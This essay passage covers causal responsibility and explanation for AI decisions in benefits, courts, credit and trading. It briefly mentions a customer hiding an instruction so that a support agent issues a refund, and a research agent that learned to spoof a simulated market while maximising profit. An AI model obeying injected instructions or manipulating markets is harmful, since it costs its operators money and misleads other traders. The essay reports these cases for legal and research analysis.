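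Suppose a benefits office has three agents from different suppliers vote on whether to stop a claimant's payments. If at least two vote to stop them, an official decides whether to approve. All three wrongly vote to stop payments to an eligible claimant, and the official approves. Changing any one vote would still leave a majority, so none of the votes passes the but-for test. The official's approval does pass, so under this test the only human involved is the sole cause. A developer who reran the decision with one vote changed at a time would also find that no vote had an effect.

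Actual causation, in the version that lets other variables take values they didn't have, counts each vote as a cause, because the vote would have been decisive if one of the other agents had voted differently. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives each vote a degree of responsibility, 1 / (1 + k), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before the vote in question mattered. Nashed and colleagues used the same measure to rank the causes of a robot's moves. With three votes to none, k is 1 and each vote has a responsibility of 1/2. With two votes to one, k would be 0 and each vote to stop would have a responsibility of 1. The official's approval has a responsibility of 1 either way.

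Responsibility depends on the facts, while blame also depends on what someone knew before acting. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten, only one of whom has live bullets, though nobody knows who. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame is the expected responsibility:

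blame = Σ (probability of a situation × responsibility in that situation)

Suppose a supplier knows that when its agent wrongly votes to stop payments, both other agents do the same in 40% of cases, exactly one does in another 40%, and neither does in 20%. The supplier also expects the official to approve every majority vote. The degree of blame for its agent's vote is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6.

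The official believed that 2% of unanimous votes were wrong, so on that belief the degree of blame is 0.02. But if an unread audit in the official's inbox reported an error rate of 30%, the claimant's lawyer could argue that the degree of blame is 0.30.

| | Passes the but-for test | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's vote | No | 1/2 | 0.6, given what its supplier knew |
| The official's approval | Yes | 1 | 0.02 on the official's own belief, 0.30 on the audit |

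Chockler and Halpern make a similar point about a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero if judged by what the doctor knew, but high if judged by what the doctor should have known from reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. The formula doesn't determine which state of knowledge a court should use.

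The four degrees of responsibility in the benefits case add up to 2.5, so they can't be read as shares of the damages. They also fall as more agents take part. If 11 agents voted unanimously, each vote would have a responsibility of only 1/6. An office could therefore make every supplier look less responsible by buying more agents. Halpern admits the definition is naive, suggests variants that weight some participants more heavily, and accepts that legal uses may need something different.

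Later work on agents that act in sequence addresses this problem. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) argues that a measure of responsibility should consider an agent's ability to manipulate its own score. It also proposes a definition of actual cause that accounts more closely for how one agent's actions depend on another's. The method that Triantafyllou and colleagues later applied to a simulated sepsis ward produces shares of responsibility that add up, but only under assumptions about background factors that no record can confirm.

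Courts also consider whether someone's behaviour was normal. In one of Halpern's examples, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he acted maliciously. A customer who hides an instruction in a message to make a support agent issue a refund resembles the malicious Bob. The developer could argue that the customer alone caused the loss, but the shop could reply that such attacks are so common that a competent developer would have prepared for them.

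Halpern brings such judgements into a causal model by ranking situations from more to less normal, partly according to legal standards. A modeller can then remove almost any unwanted cause by choosing a convenient ranking. Halpern sees an advantage in making people argue openly about which model is right, as lawyers already do informally, but a court would still have to settle the argument.

### Who has to prove causation

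A claimant normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm, and in many countries must show that this is more likely than not. When an agent treats people, even unlimited evidence may not settle whether that standard is met.

In the hypothetical trial where treatment A helps 30% of patients and treatment B helps 60%, the chance that B would have helped a patient for whom A failed is between 43% and 86%. If an agent wrongly recommended A, neither the family nor the hospital can prove whether B would probably have worked, so the case depends on which of them has the burden of proof on causation. An expert who reports a single figure, such as 43% from the Gumbel-max model, would decide the case through an assumption that the trial can't test.

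The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a court must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

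The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the sepsis patient's family might be able to use it, but the claimant who lost benefit payments could not. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a link between the fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving such claims to national law.

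Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation in other ways, for instance by showing that the harm would have happened anyway.

### Risk scores for bail and sentencing

Some US courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release people before trial or how to sentence them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score whose developer kept its method secret, provided that the score wasn't decisive and came with warnings about its limits.

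Nearest counterfactuals offer defendants little recourse in pretrial decisions. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, relies on nine factors, including age, the current charge, past convictions and missed court dates. A defendant could learn that the score would have been lower at 30 instead of 22, or with one fewer conviction. That helps someone whose record wrongly includes another person's conviction, but other defendants can't change these factors in time for their hearing. Removing a conviction from the record might also lower the score without changing the defendant's risk.

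Barabas, Virza and colleagues argued in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018) that courts should use data to find out what causes crime and missed hearings, and which interventions would reduce them. For example, a defendant who forgets dates and one who can't get time off work may both have a 30% risk of missing court. The risk score doesn't show this difference, but a judge who knew the causes could send a reminder to the first and reschedule the hearing for the second.

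In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Fishbane, Ouss and Shah reported that a clearer summons form reduced missed court dates in New York City by 13%, and that text messages reduced them by 21%. An experiment is enough to estimate average effects like these, without a full causal model. Past records alone could mislead, because if judges order supervision mainly for people they consider risky, supervision may appear to increase crime, much as the blood-pressure drug appeared to raise pressure.

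Knowing what would lower a risk doesn't settle what a court should do. A judge may have to decide on release when no suitable programme has a place. An intervention such as electronic monitoring can also be a heavy burden on someone who hasn't been convicted. Many people think a sentence should depend on what the person did, however well some treatment might work.

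## Finance: credit refusals and automated trading

When a US lender refuses someone credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles that person to specific reasons. ECOA is an anti-discrimination law, but Congress also hoped that refused applicants would learn where they fell short. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B.

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation, under which failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely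 to help.

Under Regulation B, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must list it even if its connection to repayment is unclear. The lender must therefore describe its decision rule truthfully, but it doesn't have to make any causal claim about the applicant's finances.

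### From a score to a list of reasons

A traditional credit scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. Under the commentary, the lender can choose the reasons for a refusal by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives similar results. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200.

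| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall from those who just passed | Shortfall from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | 70 | 15 | 30 |
| Years in current job | 30 | 50 | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| Existing debts | 60 | 60 | 65 | 0 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 35 | 40 | −15 | −10 |
| Total | 180 | 200 | 220 | 20 | 40 |

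The first method ranks years in the current job highest, and the second ranks income highest. The lender can list both when there are only four factors, but when there are hundreds, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

For a scorecard like this one, the second method gives the same numbers as SHAP with independent filling, apart from the sign. Each factor adds its points separately, so revealing the applicant's income changes the expected total by 40 − 70 = −30, whatever else is already known. Lenders with more complicated models often use feature attribution for the same purpose and report the inputs with the most negative scores. But these scores lack the guarantee that comes with a simple sum, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they can fail to show how a flexible model responds to a change in an input.

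The law firm Hudson Cook describes CFPB examinations of car lenders that used very large numbers of inputs. The lenders had not validated that their methods for selecting reasons for credit refusals produced accurate results.

### True reasons that make bad advice

Suppose the lender in the example gives 1 point for each $1,000 of annual income and 6 points for each year in the current job. The applicant earns $40,000, has been in the job for five years and receives a refusal notice that lists "income". The notice is accurate, and an extra $20,000 would raise the score from 180 to the required 200. The applicant finds a new job that pays $60,000 and applies again. The higher income adds 20 points, but the applicant loses the 30 points for five years in the old job, so the score falls to 170. Staying in the old job for two more years and getting raises totalling $8,000 would have added the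 20 points needed.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, use the same pair of inputs to argue that lists of reasons and nearest counterfactuals both include only a few inputs, which is helpful only under unstated assumptions.

One assumption is that changing an input corresponds to a clear action with no side effects. Another is that a lender can compare unlike changes by looking at how much each input varies in its data. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders would then give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard a year of waiting would be for that person.

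The explanations also assume that changing an input affects only the loan decision. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one to qualify for a loan. The explanations further assume that the model won't change, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that the only possible outcomes are approval and refusal. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who reads "length of employment" can't tell whether more time would help or hurt. And an applicant who learns how to qualify may not realise that the advice leads to a loan with a high interest rate.

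A causal model deals with the first assumption but helps with few of the others. It can predict that a new job resets the years of employment, but it contains no information about what the applicant wants in life. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could learn this only by collecting far more private information, so respecting applicants' choices would mean intruding on their privacy.

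They also warn against replacing reasons with counterfactuals altogether. A search for the easiest change may leave out factors the applicant can't change, even if those factors counted most against the applicant. A person who suspects discrimination needs to know about those factors.

### The rules after the 2025 and 2026 changes

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that had given lenders more guidance on complex models, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Circular 2022-03 ruled out the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). Circular 2023-03 barred lenders from picking reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist when none of them was accurate. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

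*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued a new circular, 2026-03, on 5 May 2026. This is unconfirmed, and the circular is probably the 2022 one with the wrong number and date. Liput's description closely matches the one in *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, including the reference to "uninterpretable" models. The CFPB also withdrew the circular that set up the series. In early December 2026, the CFPB's *Recent updates* listed no circular from that year, but this is weak evidence, since the list also omitted a major rule from April. Ncontracts, a compliance software company, also reports that the CFPB removed thousands of pages from its website from May onwards.

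Regulation B and its commentary require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, with no exception for machine learning.

The April rule amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises three changes:

- The regulation no longer contains the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking rule could be unlawful because it fell more heavily on a protected group.
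- The ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements of an intention to discriminate.
- For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes.

The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the provisions on refusal notices are unchanged. But the first change affects what an applicant can do with an explanation. Suppose a causal analysis shows that a lender's use of postcodes passes on the effects of race. Under the old text, that could support a claim unless the lender showed a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Under the new text, someone must also show that the lender designed or applied the postcode rule intending to advantage or disadvantage people by race, and no analysis of the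 model alone can establish that intention. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on effects.

The change may not last. A housing group has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule, and two other organisations filed a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

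### Who would gain from causal recourse

A refused applicant would gain the most from causal recourse, by learning which action is likely to work and roughly how likely. Even learning that nothing will help for two years could be useful, because the applicant could stop paying application fees.

A regulator could use the same model to check whether some groups have to do much more than others to get credit. It needs only the lender's software and data to check that the stated reasons are accurate. The regulator will have less data on small businesses, because a separate May 2026 rule dropped the requirement that lenders report why they refused these businesses' applications.

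Lenders' incentives are more mixed. Some applicants would return as better borrowers, but others would borrow from a competitor once their finances improved. Lenders also have three reasons to resist.

The first risk is gaming, where applicants raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Avasarala and colleagues give the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts. Improvement-focused recourse would reduce this risk, but the lender would need to know what causes repayment, and an ordinary credit model only predicts it.

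Lenders also want to protect their models. Barocas and colleagues observe that offering many alternatives, or a tool for trying out changes, eventually reveals the model. With the scorecard above, a rival could change one factor at a time and work out every weight. A short list of vague reasons reveals much less.

The last reason is responsibility for advice that fails. Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has since changed. But if a recession began before then, the lender would have to lend to people it now expected to default. A promise that expired after six months would limit this risk but would exclude advice that takes longer to follow.

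Without such an obligation, the lender can recommend whatever serves its own interest. Barocas and colleagues describe how a lender could steer an applicant towards the interest rate that earns the lender the most profit. A better causal model would make such advice more effective but not fairer.

There is little evidence of how real borrowers would respond to causal advice, because Karimi, Plečko, Avasarala and their colleagues only calculated or simulated the results of following it. A lender could run a field trial by randomly giving refused applicants either the usual notice or one with causal advice, then comparing how many obtain credit within a year and how many of those repay. If the advice raised the share who obtain credit from 20% to 23%, the trial would need nearly 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

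### Reconstructing a crash

Cause and effect are much harder to work out in automated trading than in credit scoring. A credit model's task ends once it has scored an applicant, but a trading agent's orders move the prices that it and other agents respond to next.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered, in what is now known as the Flash Crash. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it from trading records. In their joint report that September, they focused on an automated program that a mutual fund company used to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Futures are contracts to buy or sell at a set price later. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

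High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, such a program raises its sales from 900 to 2,700, even if no new buyers have arrived. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

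Other researchers studying the same events have stressed different causes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. That makes a sudden change in their strategies an unlikely cause, but an unchanged strategy can still worsen a fall when conditions change.

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, misleads other traders about supply. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. Yet Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in 2017 that a large sell order in an already fragile market would have been enough to trigger the crash, and that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused it.

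Detailed records can't settle such a dispute because they show who traded and when, but not how everyone else would have traded if one seller had stayed away.

### Rerunning a market

In 2019, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues compared two ways to explore that question with a market simulator. Market replay feeds the recorded orders back into a simulated exchange, with one trader's orders added or removed. The other orders stay the same, so the other traders don't react to the change. If investigators removed the mutual fund's sales from the Flash Crash, the replay would still include traders rushing to resell the fund's contracts, even though they would never have bought them.

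In an interactive simulation, artificial traders respond to prices, so removing one seller also changes what the others do. But researchers have to write the rules those traders follow, and a crash in the simulation may result from those rules. Replaying real orders avoids this problem, but those orders can't react to the seller's removal. Investigators could do better by running the firms' own trading agents together, if the firms had kept the exact versions and supplied them.

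Engineers can explain some trading failures without a model of the market. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. An engineer could find this fault by rerunning the 212 customer orders on that server.

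Simulators can also help explain why an agent placed an order, which matters in law. US law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel an order before anyone accepts it, and an agent that learns by trial and error has no written plan to inspect. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), Byrd trained an agent to maximise profit in a simulated market, and it learned to spoof without anyone programming it to. An investigator could rerun such an agent in a simulated market where other traders can't see its large orders. If it stopped placing them, that would be strong evidence that it had placed them to influence other traders.

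### What supervisors require of trading firms

Supervisors have put more weight on limits and off switches than on explanations. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits or appear to be mistakes. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 to settle charges that it had broken this rule.

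EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to test trading algorithms before use and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. High-frequency firms must also keep accurate, time-stamped records of their orders, including cancelled ones. When 27,000 contracts change hands in 14 seconds, a supervisor has no time to read an explanation before deciding whether to stop an agent. Explanations become useful afterwards, when the firm has to decide whether it is safe to switch the agent on again.

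One EU requirement does call for causal knowledge. A firm's tests must ensure that its algorithm won't contribute to disorderly trading. Running the algorithm on past prices can't show this, because past prices don't respond to its orders. The mutual fund's program would have looked harmless in such a test, since the recorded volume would not have risen as the program sold.
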